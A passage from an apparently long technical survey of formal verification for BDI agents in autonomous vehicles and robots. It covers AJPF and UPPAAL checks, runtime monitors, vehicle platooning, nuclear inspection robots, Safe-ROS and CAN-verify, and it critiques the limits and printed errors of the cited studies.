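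The assumptions saved less than half an hour for the cruise control. Ferrando and colleagues' other 2021 case, a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, could not be checked without assumptions. A GWENDOLEN agent drives the rover between four points, raising and lowering its camera mast and moving its arm on the way. The property required that whenever the agent patrols point *a* with the mast open and the arm closed, it eventually patrols point *b* with the mast closed and the arm open.

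The environment has eight facts, which form 256 subsets. Without assumptions, AJPF ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes, but with nine assumptions it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states.

Two of these assumptions rule out the mast or the arm being open and closed at once. Alone, they would still allow 144 of the 256 subsets. The others concern order and causation. For example, the rover cannot complete a movement before its wheels, mast and arm are ready, and an instruction to open the mast always results in an open mast.

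The assumption about opening the mast is much stronger than the assumption that a mast cannot be both open and closed, because motors can fail. This result therefore depends on working motors, unlike results from the usual AJPF environment. Ferrando and colleagues tested the monitor by making the mast fail to open in the simulation. The monitor reported an error only when the agent gave its next command, to turn the rover, because until then a broken mast looked the same as a slow one. Reporting the fault sooner would have required a time limit for opening the mast.

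### A program that is safe only with a careful driver

The original cruise control could override the driver. It would not accelerate in unsafe conditions, and it braked even while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Many people think an autonomous vehicle should not override its driver, so Ferrando and colleagues removed both restrictions.

The altered program fails the check in the unstructured environment because the car never brakes if conditions become unsafe and the driver keeps accelerating. It passes under the assumptions because the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe. Both of AJPF's results are correct, but the assumption excludes the situation in which the program is dangerous.

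Ferrando and colleagues then connected the altered program to a motorway simulator in which the driver could accelerate at any time. They could make the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, recording the event *driver_accelerates* and the state in which it was not permitted.

For the original program, the same error would be a false alarm, because AJPF proved the property without any assumptions, so it holds however the driver behaves. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a violation need not be dangerous, and leave the problem of telling harmless violations from serious ones to later work. Given enough computing time, developers could start on this by removing one assumption at a time and repeating the check. If the property still holds, that assumption only saves time, and violating it does not affect the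 result. This would be harder for the rover, because AJPF may run out of memory again.

### After the alarm

If a violation occurs during testing, the developers can weaken the assumption, generate a new environment and monitor, and repeat the check until the tests produce no more violations. With the altered cruise control, they would then discover that the property is false and that they have to change the program.

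When an assumption fails on the road, the system has to respond immediately. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person, switching to a fail-safe system, or reasoning again about whether the current situation is safe. Dennis adds the option of recording the violation for later analysis. None of these papers works out which response to choose, and the choice is hard for the cruise control. The person who could take over is the driver, who has just accelerated in unsafe conditions. A fail-safe system that braked would restore the override that the developers deliberately removed. Logging the violation could only help prevent later crashes.

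In the 2021 experiments, the monitor took on average about half a millisecond to process an event from the cruise control and 0.68 milliseconds for one from the rover, and neither average grew with the length of the run. This delay matters less than the fact that the monitor detects an unsafe acceleration only after it has begun, because the car may need much longer than a millisecond to stop.

The guarantee does not necessarily return when the driver lifts their foot again. AJPF explored only the states the agent can reach while the assumptions hold. After a violation, the agent may have a combination of beliefs and intentions that did not occur during the check, and even permitted input could then lead it to do something AJPF did not examine.

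The monitor also depends on the same information as the agent. If the sensors report *safe* when a lorry is blocking the lane, an acceleration satisfies the assumption and the monitor reports no violation.

### Testing or proof

The program, the driver and the traffic together caused the crash in the simulator, but the proof covered only the program. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of agent systems*, had raised this kind of concern more generally, asking how much formal verification contributes to confidence that an agent system will behave appropriately once people use it. He concluded that verification approaches on their own were "too narrowly focussed" and argued for a change of direction.

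Testing can cover the whole system, but BDI programs are hard to test thoroughly. Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield studied this difficulty by counting the paths through them. A small example shows how quickly the number of paths can grow.

An agent might have a goal with two plans of three steps each. It may try either plan first, and any step may fail. If the agent gives up when its plan fails, each plan has one path in which every step succeeds and three in which a step fails, so there are eight paths in total. Many BDI programs try another plan after a failure. If this agent does so, there are 26 paths.

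If each of those steps is itself a goal, again with two plans of three actions each, the program is still small, with 14 plans and 36 actions. It has 100 paths if a failed plan always means a failed goal, but about 4.8 million if the agent tries the other plan after every failure. Nobody could test them all by hand, and the count does not include changes in what the agent perceives along the way.

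The task is far easier if testers only want to see every action succeed once and fail once. In the example, 72 tests are enough, since each of the 36 actions has two outcomes. But these tests could easily miss an error that depends on a combination of events, like that of the robot that stops for an obstacle unless it also sees a path.

A model checker covers the combinations, often with less work than the number of paths suggests. If the agent moves on to its other plan with the same beliefs whichever step has failed, the three failures lead to the same state, and the search continues from there only once. If the agent records each failure as a separate belief, the failures lead to different states and the search must continue from each. Merging states also doesn't prevent the doubling with every new fact from outside, which is why the rover could not be checked without assumptions.

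Because the methods have different strengths and weaknesses, it makes sense to combine them. In 2021, Ferrando and colleagues cited a slogan from a 2014 position paper by Timothy Hinrichs and others, "model check what you can, runtime verify the rest", and suggested adding software testing as a further stage. Model checking would then cover the agent's choices in every situation that the assumptions allow. Tests with the monitor switched on would show how often real situations violate those assumptions, and could reveal faults in the sensors and controls, which are outside the agent's program.

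Nobody has yet reported such tests of the cruise control with real drivers. The team produced the published violation by making a simulated driver accelerate in unsafe conditions. Tests in ordinary traffic would probably produce violations quickly, because drivers are often still accelerating when the car in front begins to brake.

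## A vehicle platoon: deadlines and several agents

The cruise-control property had no deadline, so a car that waited a minute before braking would satisfy it, even after travelling 1.7 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour. Deadlines matter even more in a platoon, a line of vehicles in which a professional driver drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically, a few metres apart.

In *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) gave each vehicle a GWENDOLEN agent that handles joining and leaving the platoon, while ordinary control software manages speed, steering and spacing. They ran the same agent code in a driving simulator and on small outdoor robot vehicles.

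### How a vehicle joins

Suppose a car wants to join the middle of the platoon, in front of a vehicle X.

1. The car's agent sends the leader a request that names the position it wants.
2. If the platoon is not yet at its maximum length and no other vehicle is joining or leaving, the leader tells X to drop back.
3. Once X has opened a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends the car its agreement.
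4. The car's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the car approaches the vehicle in front.
6. When the car is less than 20 metres from that vehicle, the agent switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
7. The leader tells X to reduce the gap to its normal size, about five metres, and then confirms that the car has joined.

The distances come from the first version of the study, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*.

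The leader handles one request at a time for safety. Suppose one vehicle is about to leave while the vehicle behind it makes room for a newcomer. If the first vehicle leaves early, the platoon has a very large gap, and closing it could cause a crash with the newcomer.

### What AJPF checked

Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check the agent of a single vehicle. One property was that a vehicle which never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to join. With G(x) for "the agent has the goal x", it reads

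□(G(join) ∧ ¬B(agreement)) ⇒ □¬D(change_lane)

This formula covers only runs in which the agreement never arrives, so a car that changed lane a second before receiving the agreement would not violate it. Kamali and colleagues also give a stronger formula, which forbids the lane change until the agent believes it has the agreement, and present the formula above as an instance of it.

The weaker formula is enough if the verification environment can always keep withholding the agreement. When a car changes lane too early, AJPF then also explores the run in which the agreement never comes, and that run is a counterexample. But if the environment answered every request, we would learn nothing from the formula about cars that ask to join.

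They also verified a required-action property, which is that a vehicle eventually starts to change lane if it wants to join the platoon, is not yet in the right lane, and eventually gets an agreement whenever it means to send a request. Without the assumption about the agreement, the property would fail because the vehicle might wait forever.

The agent checks took about 20 minutes. The 12 hours given for some properties in the paper's conclusion is left over from the 2016 version. The team used a structured environment to make the search feasible, so the result does not cover completely unexpected input.

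### Adding clocks

AJPF could not check the whole platoon because it cannot express time limits and would have taken too long to search the combined states of several agents. Kamali and colleagues therefore also used UPPAAL, a model checker designed for systems with time limits.

UPPAAL works on timed automata, which are diagrams of states and the moves between them, with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A move can reset a clock to zero. *A Tutorial on Uppaal* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2005) gives the example of a lamp. Pressing its button turns it on dimly. A second press within five time units makes the lamp bright, and a later one turns it off.

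A clock can restrict an automaton in two ways. A *guard* on a move limits when the automaton may make it, and an *invariant* on a state limits how long the automaton may stay there. To model a lane change that takes 15 to 25 seconds, one can reset a clock when the change starts, put the guard "at least 15" on the move that completes it, and give the lane-changing state the invariant "at most 25". With only the guard "between 15 and 25" and no invariant, the automaton could wait past 25 seconds and never complete the change.

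Kamali and colleagues modelled a leader and three other vehicles. UPPAAL checked each property in under three seconds, largely because the leader handles only one request at a time. One property was that if a vehicle has received the leader's agreement, then the gap for it is open. Another was that a completed join takes between 50 and 90 seconds:

A□(join_completed ⇒ (50 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 90))

Here A□ means "always, on every run", and *t* is a clock that measures how long the vehicle has been trying to join.

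The bounds should follow from the times assumed for each step, but the times printed in the paper give a different total.

| Step | Printed time | Time that would fit the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| X opens the gap | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| The driver changes lane | 15–25 s | 15–25 s |
| The car approaches the vehicle in front | 5–15 s | 5–15 s |
| X closes the gap | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| Total | 30–70 s | 50–90 s |

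The paper's bounds of 30 to 50 seconds for leaving also fit only if changing the gap takes 15 to 25 seconds, so the time printed for that step is probably an error.

A more important limitation is that the property applies only to completed joins. The model allows a lane change to fail, in which case the leader stops waiting and has X close the gap. The property would therefore hold even if no vehicle ever joined the platoon.

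In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) ruled out that case by checking that at least one run leads to a completed join. They also added a controller that waits for free space before changing lane and gives up if none appears in time. The bounds stayed the same because the wait counts towards the time already allowed for the lane change. They did not repeat the AJPF checks, reasoning that only other parts of the system had changed, but they also mention "minor changes" to the agent program. If those changes affected the agent's decisions, the earlier AJPF results might no longer apply.

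### Combining the two results

AJPF checks the real agent program with a simplified vehicle and simplified communication. UPPAAL checks timed models of the vehicles and their messages, but with a simplified agent. Kamali and colleagues prove a theorem that combines the results.

For two vehicles, let A₁ and A₂ be the real agents, V₁ and V₂ the timed models of the vehicles, and C the timed model of their messages. A prime marks a simplified version: V′ and C′ have no clocks, and A′ has no beliefs or goals, only inputs and outputs. The symbol ∥ means "running together with", and ⊨ means "satisfies". Suppose the two model checkers establish that

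V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φ  (AJPF)

V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φ  (AJPF)

V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ τ  (UPPAAL)

where φ is a property of an agent's beliefs, goals and actions, and τ is a property of the timing or of the platoon as a whole. Then the full system satisfies both:

V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φ ∧ τ

φ can be checked without the clocks because removing them only adds runs. For example, a message that must arrive within three seconds in C may arrive at any time in C′. If the agent behaves correctly in every run of the simplified system, it also does so in the timed system's smaller set of runs. This argument requires φ to concern one agent at a time, and it does not allow formulas that mix the two kinds of property, such as "within five seconds, the agent believes it has started".

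The argument for τ is that the agent program contains no time limits, so replacing A with A′ does not change the timing. Kamali and colleagues assume that the agent reasons so quickly that its delay does not matter, which is reasonable when a join takes most of a minute. But A′ must also send and accept messages in every order that A can, and the absence of time limits does not guarantee this.

Dennis gives an example of how the platoon results combine. AJPF shows that a vehicle starts to join only if it believes it has an agreement, and UPPAAL shows that the gap is open whenever a vehicle has received an agreement. Together, these results imply that no vehicle starts to join before its gap is open.

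### Where an error could escape

Kamali and colleagues built the simplified agent from the 1,396 states that AJPF generated for the real one. An algorithm removed the internal beliefs and intentions, deleted the 650 states this left empty, and merged equivalent states, leaving 174. Further merging reduced these to 34. The team then produced the final 29-state UPPAAL automaton by hand, because AJPF can record a new belief and an action in the same state, whereas UPPAAL needs a separate step for each. They also had to add the timing.

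A mistake in that last stage could go unnoticed. Suppose a driver fails to change lane, and the leader closes the gap. Suppose also that the real agent keeps its old belief that it has an agreement, while the handwritten automaton discards it. The real agent could then tell the driver to try again, although the gap is gone. AJPF would find no violation because the real agent believes it has an agreement, and UPPAAL would find none because the automaton waits for a new agreement. The conclusion drawn from combining the two checks would therefore be false.

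The 2016 version had a partial safeguard against such mistakes. The team wrote the UPPAAL models by hand, extracted formulas describing the models' behaviour without the timing, and used AJPF to check those formulas on the real agent. A formula stating that the agent never retries without a new agreement would expose the error in this example. Dennis says the simplified agent leaves out many edge cases, such as receiving an agreement it did not request, so the timing results do not cover the real agent's behaviour in those cases.

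Simplifying the vehicle caused verification to miss an error in the agent. In the team's first attempt, the verification environment reported a successful lane change every time the agent requested one, so AJPF did not reveal that the agent had no plans for a failed lane change. The team discovered this in simulation, then corrected both the environment and the agent. The theorem could not have helped, because it relates the simplified models to the timed ones, not to real vehicles.

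The study also assumes reliable communication. If messages are delayed, the platoon should adjust or break up, depending on how serious the delay is, but the verified program does neither. When Kamali and colleagues added these two procedures, AJPF could no longer verify any property.

### Evacuating within 60 seconds

The smart home's fire rule can also have a deadline:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇≤60 D(evacuate))

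This means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it attempts an evacuation within 60 seconds. But the 60 seconds start only when the agent forms the belief, so a slow smoke detector could take several minutes without violating the rule. A more useful requirement is that the alarm sounds within 60 seconds of smoke reaching the detector. Guaranteeing this requires an upper limit on every delay in between. The numbers below are only illustrative.

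| Delay | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| From smoke reaching the detector to its report | 30 s |
| From the report to the agent's belief *fire* | 5 s |
| From the belief to the attempt to evacuate | 10 s |
| From the attempt to the alarm sounding | 5 s |
| Total | 50 s |

Equipment tests can support the time limits for the detector and the alarm. The time limit from belief to attempt depends on the agent's other work. Suppose each turn of its reasoning cycle takes at most half a second, and at most 19 other intentions are ahead of the evacuation. If the agent takes one step from each in order, it reaches the evacuation within 20 turns, or ten seconds. The limit no longer holds if one of those intentions locks the others out.

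The platoon theorem would not apply directly, because it assumes that the agent causes no delay. Here the agent may take ten of the 60 seconds, so the simplified agent in UPPAAL would need its own clock. Someone would also have to show that the real program keeps to the ten-second limit.

To check the total, one can add a small automaton that only observes the others. It enters a state called *waiting* and sets its clock *x* to zero when smoke reaches the detector, and it leaves that state when the alarm sounds. While it is waiting, it must ignore further smoke, since otherwise each new puff would restart the clock. The property is

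A□(waiting ⇒ x ≤ 60)

A home that never sounds the alarm violates this property after 60 seconds, but it would satisfy one with the same form as the platoon's: "if the alarm has sounded, then it took at most 60 seconds".

The model must also allow time to continue past the deadline. If a modeller gives a state the invariant "at most 60" but no way to leave it, time in the model stops at 60 seconds, and the check passes even though the alarm never sounds. UPPAAL can detect this with a separate deadlock check, which Kamali and colleagues also ran on their extended platoon.

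## Robots that must leave a dangerous place or recharge

The smart home's 60-second limit had to start when smoke reached the detector, but AJPF's required-action properties start with the agent's belief. A robot in a radioactive store can therefore satisfy all of these properties and still stay in a dangerous place if it never believes it is in danger.

### What the agent believes and what is true

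The older way to verify a machine of this kind is to model its decisions and its physical motion together, in a *hybrid automaton*, a diagram of states in which quantities such as speed change continuously. The safety requirement is then □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. In their 2014 paper, Dennis and colleagues argued that this approach copes badly with complicated decisions. They proposed checking the agent alone, against a different requirement:

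□B(¬bad)

Dennis and colleagues explain the formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Read literally, it requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no belief either way satisfies the explanation but not the formula. AJPF allows "not" only in front of a belief, so it can check only □¬B(bad), which matches the explanation. Similarly, they replace ◇good with ◇B(good).

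This change removes the physical world from the check, so AJPF does not have to compute where the robot ends up after each action. Researchers can also check each agent separately and combine the results by logical deduction. Dennis and colleagues consider this the right check when an agent replaces a human operator and engineers already trust the control system. The main question is then whether the agent makes the choices a person would make with the same information.

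The drawback is that an agent can miss a hazard without violating the property. A robot with a dead radiation sensor never believes that it is in danger, so it satisfies □¬B(danger) wherever it goes, and removing the sensor would make the property easier to prove.

The formula also suits only dangers that the agent can avoid by its own choices. Radiation comes from outside, so □¬B(danger) fails as soon as the verification environment supplies the belief, however well the robot reacts. For such hazards, the useful check is a required-action property:

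□(B(danger) ⇒ ◇D(leave))

A missed hazard does not violate this property either. To conclude that the robot gets out, one needs a claim about sensing and a claim about movement as well:

□(danger ⇒ ◇B(danger))

□(D(leave) ⇒ ◇away)

When all three conditions hold, danger leads the robot to believe it is in danger, that belief leads it to try to leave, and the attempt succeeds. AJPF can establish only that the belief leads to the attempt.

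### An inspection robot in a nuclear store

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues tried to cover sensing and movement too in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, first posted in 2022 and revised in August 2026. In their simulation, a wheeled robot visits 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store and measures the radiation at each. If the level is too high, the robot must abandon the mission and return to waypoint 0, the door, where it can be decontaminated. The robot runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages.

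One node classifies each radiation reading as green (below 120), orange (from 120) or red (from 250). The agent, written in GWENDOLEN, receives the belief *danger_orange* or *danger_red*. Its plan for visiting the next waypoint has a guard that allows it only if the agent has neither belief and is not already going to the door. When the level turns red, this plan applies:

```
+danger_red : { ~B going(0), B location_coordinate(0,door,X,Y,Z) }
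        <- +going(0), move(X,Y,Z);
```

The guard looks up the coordinates of the door. The agent then records that it is going to waypoint 0 and sends the order to move. It has the same plan for *danger_orange*. This makes it more cautious than its written requirements, under which the robot must continue inspecting unless the level is red.

Luckcuck and colleagues used AJPF to verify the following property, and the same one for orange:

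□(B(danger_red) ⇒ ◇B(going(0)))

The right-hand side is a belief that the agent adds just before it moves. As with the cruise control's belief about braking, the property would still hold if a programmer deleted `move(X,Y,Z)` from the plan. Luckcuck and colleagues used the belief because the move action takes map coordinates, and AJPF's property language does not handle decimal numbers well. D(move) without the coordinates would not identify the retreat, since the robot's latest action is often a move to some other waypoint. A programmer could instead give the retreat its own action, such as `return_to_door`, and check D(return_to_door).

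The program has a more serious weakness when a route is blocked. If the navigation software reports a failed move, the published plan only prints "Failure". The agent keeps the belief *going(0)*, and neither danger plan can run while it holds that belief. If the robot fails to reach the door after an orange warning and the level then rises to red, no plan applies and the robot stays where it is. Both verified properties still hold in this run, because the agent believes it is going to the door. The program needs another plan that responds to a failed return, for example by trying a different route or calling for help.

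### Contracts for the sensor and the wheels

Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a contract for each node in first-order logic, which can express statements about all waypoints or positions at once. A contract consists of an assumption A about the node's input and a guarantee G about its output. It means that if the input satisfies A, the node eventually produces output that satisfies G. Contracts can be chained if one node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption:

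A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁,  G₁ ⇒ A₂,  A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂

Together, these give A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂. Whoever verifies a node can choose the method that suits it.

| Node | Guarantee | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It outputs a single estimated position | Reading the code |
| Navigation | It reports arrival exactly when the robot's estimated position is the one it was sent to | 47 simulated journeys |
| Radiation sensor | When the agent orders an inspection, it classifies the reading as green, orange or red | Proof by hand |
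| Agent | It inspects, moves on or returns to the door, as the situation requires | AJPF |

The contracts imply that if the robot has a single estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantee eventually holds. In high radiation, this means the agent eventually orders a move to the door.

The derivation does not cover the radiation itself or the robot's escape. The sensor's contract takes the reading as given, so a broken sensor that reads 50 in a strong field satisfies it by reporting green. The contract also applies only when the agent orders an inspection, so it does not cover radiation between waypoints. The navigation contract does not require the robot to arrive anywhere, so a robot with jammed wheels satisfies it as long as the software never reports an arrival.

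The 47 journeys are therefore the best evidence about movement. On average, the robot stopped 21.4 cm from its destination, within the 25 cm that the navigation settings allowed, and Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that the node meets its contract. But the worst journey ended 43 cm away, outside that tolerance. The paper's standard deviation of 4 mm must be a mistake, because one result that far from the average makes the standard deviation of 47 journeys more than 3 cm.

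The agent's contract also contains an error. It requires a move to the door if the radiation is orange or red, or if there is no waypoint *i* + 1. As printed, this applies to every number *i*, not just to the robot's current waypoint. Since there is no waypoint 13, the contract requires the agent to order a return to the door at all times. The AJPF check could not have caught this because the team translated the contract into AJPF's logic by hand, and sensibly took "no next waypoint" to mean that the robot is at waypoint 12.

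A tool called VANDA turns the guarantees into runtime monitors. The monitor for high radiation checks that either the level is green or the agent's command is a move to waypoint 0. Because it checks the command instead of the agent's belief, it should detect a plan with the move deleted. If the sensor node sends an unknown colour, the monitor treats it as dangerous.

In timing tests, the robot met dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the door. Over 30 runs, the monitors added a negligible delay on average. Unlike the cruise control's monitors, the robot's monitors check guarantees but not assumptions about the surroundings, so they raise no alarm when a faulty sensor reads too low.

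Contracts also allow a node to be replaced. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover. They proved that if the wheels are ready and the level is orange or red, the agent's list of commands includes a move to waypoint 0. This property covers the command itself, so the proof would fail if the move were deleted.

### A rover that must recharge

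Luckcuck and colleagues assumed that their robot had enough battery power for the whole mission. In her later paper *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover that must stop searching when its battery runs low. The requirement is that if the rover needs to recharge, it will carry out actions to move to the charger.

The rover has two BDI agents. The goal agent chooses the destination, which is either the charger or the hottest place the sensors have found, since heat may indicate a trapped person. A conventional route planner supplies the routes, and the plan agent chooses one and compares its length with the remaining battery power. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier design with one agent, which only had to pick the shortest route.

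Dennis breaks the requirement down into four properties:

| Component | Property |
|---|---|
| Plan agent | If it believes the battery is low and the goal is not the charger, it sends the goal agent a recharge message |
| Goal agent | If it believes a recharge is needed, it makes the charger the goal |
| Route planner | Every route it suggests includes the current goal |
| Plan agent | If it believes the goal is the charger and it has a route there, it orders the rover to follow the route |

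Two general rules connect the components. When a component produces output, the components connected to it receive input. When a component receives input that satisfies its assumption, it eventually produces output that satisfies its guarantee, and it changes only the variables its contract lists as updates.

Suppose the goal is a heat source and every available route is too long for the battery. The requirement then follows in four steps:

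1. The plan agent sends a recharge message.
2. The goal agent receives it. Its contract guarantees that a recharge is needed exactly when the goal *g* is the charger. It may change only *g*, so it cannot satisfy the contract by cancelling the need for a recharge. It has to make *g* the charger.
3. The planner receives the new goal and returns a set of routes, all of which include the charger.
4. If there is at least one route, the plan agent orders the rover to follow one. If the set is empty, the rover cannot get to the charger.

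Dennis states the conclusion correctly in words: eventually, the current plan has the charger as its goal, or there is no route to the charger. But the printed formula writes the second possibility as PlanSet ≠ ∅, which means there *is* a route. A rover with a single route to a heat source, too long for its battery, would satisfy that formula immediately without ever choosing the charger.

Changing the symbol to PlanSet = ∅ is not quite enough. If there is no route to the heat source, the set is already empty, even though the rover might be able to reach the charger. The formula should require the goal to be the charger in both cases. With *too_long* for "the plan agent has received routes that are all too long", it becomes

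□(too_long ⇒ ◇(g = charger ∧ (g ∈ plan ∨ PlanSet = ∅)))

The four steps prove this version too.

The proof relies on the goal agent meeting its contract, which covers any set of positions and heat readings. Dennis points out that AJPF checked the agent only for specific positions written into the verification environment. This probably matters little for recharging, because choosing the charger does not depend on where the heat sources are.

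Fixing the heat sources during the check is a bigger problem for the rest of the contract, which requires the goal to be the hottest known position whenever it is not the charger. If the battery is full and the sensors have found no heat, no goal satisfies the contract. The contract makes no assumption that excludes this case, and a check with fixed heat sources cannot reveal it.

The conclusion also does not guarantee that the rover reaches the charger, since it may set off too late. A stronger requirement is that it never runs out of power. Luckcuck and colleagues compare two approaches to this for another rover, which inspects points on a grid. An earlier team started from the stronger requirement and showed that the components' contracts implied it. Luckcuck and colleagues worked upwards from the contracts and could derive only that the rover recharges fully when required. Working upwards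 can reveal unexpected behaviour, but it may not produce the property that people care about most.

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes a rover of this design, whose developers began with a hazard analysis and then formalised 28 requirements. The earlier team could not verify the planner's requirements by model checking on grids larger than four by four. They proved those requirements for grids of any size with Event-B, a method based on mathematical proof, but had to simplify the planner.

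### A separate agent that stops the robot

In the nuclear store, the same agent ran the mission and handled the retreat. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) separates these jobs. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, while a small BDI agent watches for one hazard and can override the navigation. This helps because the agent is small enough to verify, whereas the navigation software relies on estimates that AJPF cannot check. Industries such as nuclear power and chemical processing use the term *safety instrumented function* for a component, like this agent, that takes a set action under set conditions to prevent an accident.

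Benjumea and colleagues chose one requirement for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. If it detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. The agent has a single plan:

```
+too_close : { True } <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

A laser scanner supplies the distances. An extra node receives the navigation software's velocity commands before they reach the wheels. It normally forwards them unchanged, but after the agent performs `stop_moving`, the node replaces them with a velocity of zero.

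They used AJPF to check this property:

□(B(too_close) ⇒ ◇B(stopped))

The property being checked uses "eventually" instead of "immediately" because AJPF cannot express deadlines, a limitation Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. This weakens the requirement considerably, since a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second.

The agent itself adds the belief *stopped*, and its program never deletes it. After one stop, the property therefore holds for every later obstacle, whether or not the robot stops again. Replacing the belief with D(stop_moving) would at least show that the agent attempts to stop once. But `stop_moving` is the agent's only action, so it would remain the latest action forever. Checking repeated stops would require giving the agent another action, such as one that lets the robot continue.

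The check may also be vacuous, because the published verification environment supplies the belief *stopped* at random but never supplies *too_close*. Unless other code adds *too_close*, the trigger never occurs, and the property would hold even for an agent with no plans. Checking □¬B(too_close) would show whether this is the case. The agent very probably does satisfy the property, because its only plan has a guard that is always true, but a vacuous check would add nothing to what a reader can already see in the plan.

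Benjumea and colleagues also used Dafny to prove that the extra node sends a velocity of zero whenever a stop has been requested, and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. The proof covers a model of the node, not the node's Python code. In the model, a stop request only sets a flag, and the model sends the zero velocity when the next command arrives from the navigation software. If that software froze just after sending a forward command, the model would never send the zero. The robot would then stop only if its motor controller had a separate safeguard.

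The prototype's safety agent is therefore less independent of the navigation software than it was designed to be. The two also share a computer and a laser scanner, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should use separate hardware.

The researchers tested the robot on a mission with three inspection points and a return to the start. In a simulated waste store, it came too close to obstacles so often that they had to adjust the navigation settings, and the agent still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. They do not report the number of runs, and the result does not cover obstacles that the scanner missed.

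Benjumea and colleagues note that stopping is not always safe, because the robot may stop in a hazardous place. In the nuclear store, an obstacle on the way to the door could leave it in high radiation. They also concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do everything the present agent does, and they want a later version to take the robot back to a door. That will be much harder to verify. The agent can stop the robot just by blocking the navigation software's commands, but to drive it out, the agent needs a position, a route and working steering. For these, it must either rely on the navigation software it is supposed to supervise or have a verified replacement.

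### Finding out why a robot stayed

If a robot fails to leave a dangerous place, someone has to find out whether the fault lay in the sensor, the conversion of its reading into a belief, or the agent's choice. The design that Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* would help by sending all the robot's information to a BDI agent and an "explainer", which would store the raw sensor data together with the beliefs the agent formed from them. The paper appeared online in June 2026 but dates from October 2022, before Safe-ROS.

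In the nuclear store, such a record could show that the sensor measured 300 but the agent never acquired the belief *danger_red*. The AJPF properties could not reveal this fault. If the sensor had wrongly measured 50, the record would look normal, and investigators would need a second instrument to discover the error.

The explainer could also answer questions about actions the robot has not taken. For example, a nuclear inspector might ask why the robot cannot go to a waypoint that is too close to a waste drum. The agent would evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and the explainer would report which rule prevents the move. This tests only one situation at a time, but the inspector would not need to understand temporal logic.

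Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell have not built the system. They expect that evaluating an instruction without acting on it will require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. The developers would then have to repeat their AJPF checks with the modified cycle.

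## Patrol and delivery agents in other languages: plan choice, failure and probability

A change to an agent's reasoning cycle can change the result of a check even if the program stays the same. One part of the cycle matters particularly for required actions, namely how the agent chooses when several plans fit. Suppose a smart home has two plans for a fire:

```
+fire : { True }         <- evacuate;
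+fire : { B small_fire } <- use_sprinkler;
```

If the home believes the fire is small, both plans apply. GWENDOLEN takes the first, so the home evacuates. But *CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, points out that the definitions of agent languages usually let an agent choose any applicable plan. Under such a definition, the home may turn on the sprinkler, complete that plan and never evacuate.

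| | First applicable plan | Any applicable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | evacuates | evacuates |
| Small fire | evacuates | evacuates or uses the sprinkler |
| □(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate)) | holds | fails |

As with the robot and the obstacle, the pass in the middle column depends on the order of the plans. If the programmer changes the body of the sprinkler plan to `use_sprinkler, evacuate`, the property holds under either rule and with the plans in either order, because the home then evacuates no matter which plan it takes.

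GWENDOLEN's rule selects the first applicable plan, so a program that always reaches an action whichever applicable plan the agent chooses also reaches it under that rule. The table shows that a program can always reach an action under GWENDOLEN's rule but fail to do so when the agent may choose any applicable plan.

Researchers disagree about which behaviour to check. Luckcuck and colleagues consider it a benefit that AJPF checks the code the agent will run. Xu and colleagues object that people may learn little from such a result about how the language is meant to work, especially if the interpreter departs from the language's definition. A check of all permitted choices remains valid if developers later switch to an interpreter that chooses differently, but it can fail because of a run that the real agent would never produce, such as the one with the sprinkler.

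### How CAN-verify explores every choice

CAN, the Conceptual Agent Notation, extends AgentSpeak with goals that describe a desired state, tasks that run concurrently, and recovery from failed plans. For each action, the programmer states what the agent must believe beforehand and how the action changes its beliefs:

```
start_car : car_functional <- <{engine_off}, {engine_on}>
```

The agent can start the car only if it believes that the car works. Starting the car replaces the belief *engine_off* with *engine_on*. Actions in CAN have built-in effects, unlike in AJPF's usual verification environment. A check can therefore show that a CAN program achieves a result, such as arriving somewhere, but only on the assumption that its actions do what the programmer wrote.

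CAN-verify first checks for simple mistakes, such as an undefined action or an event that no plan handles. It then translates the program into a bigraph, a kind of diagram invented by Robin Milner in which boxes can contain other boxes and lines can connect boxes wherever they are. Archibald, Calder and colleagues designed the translation in *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (2022). The bigraph has separate regions for beliefs, desires, intentions and plans, and a line connects each event to the set of plans that respond to it.

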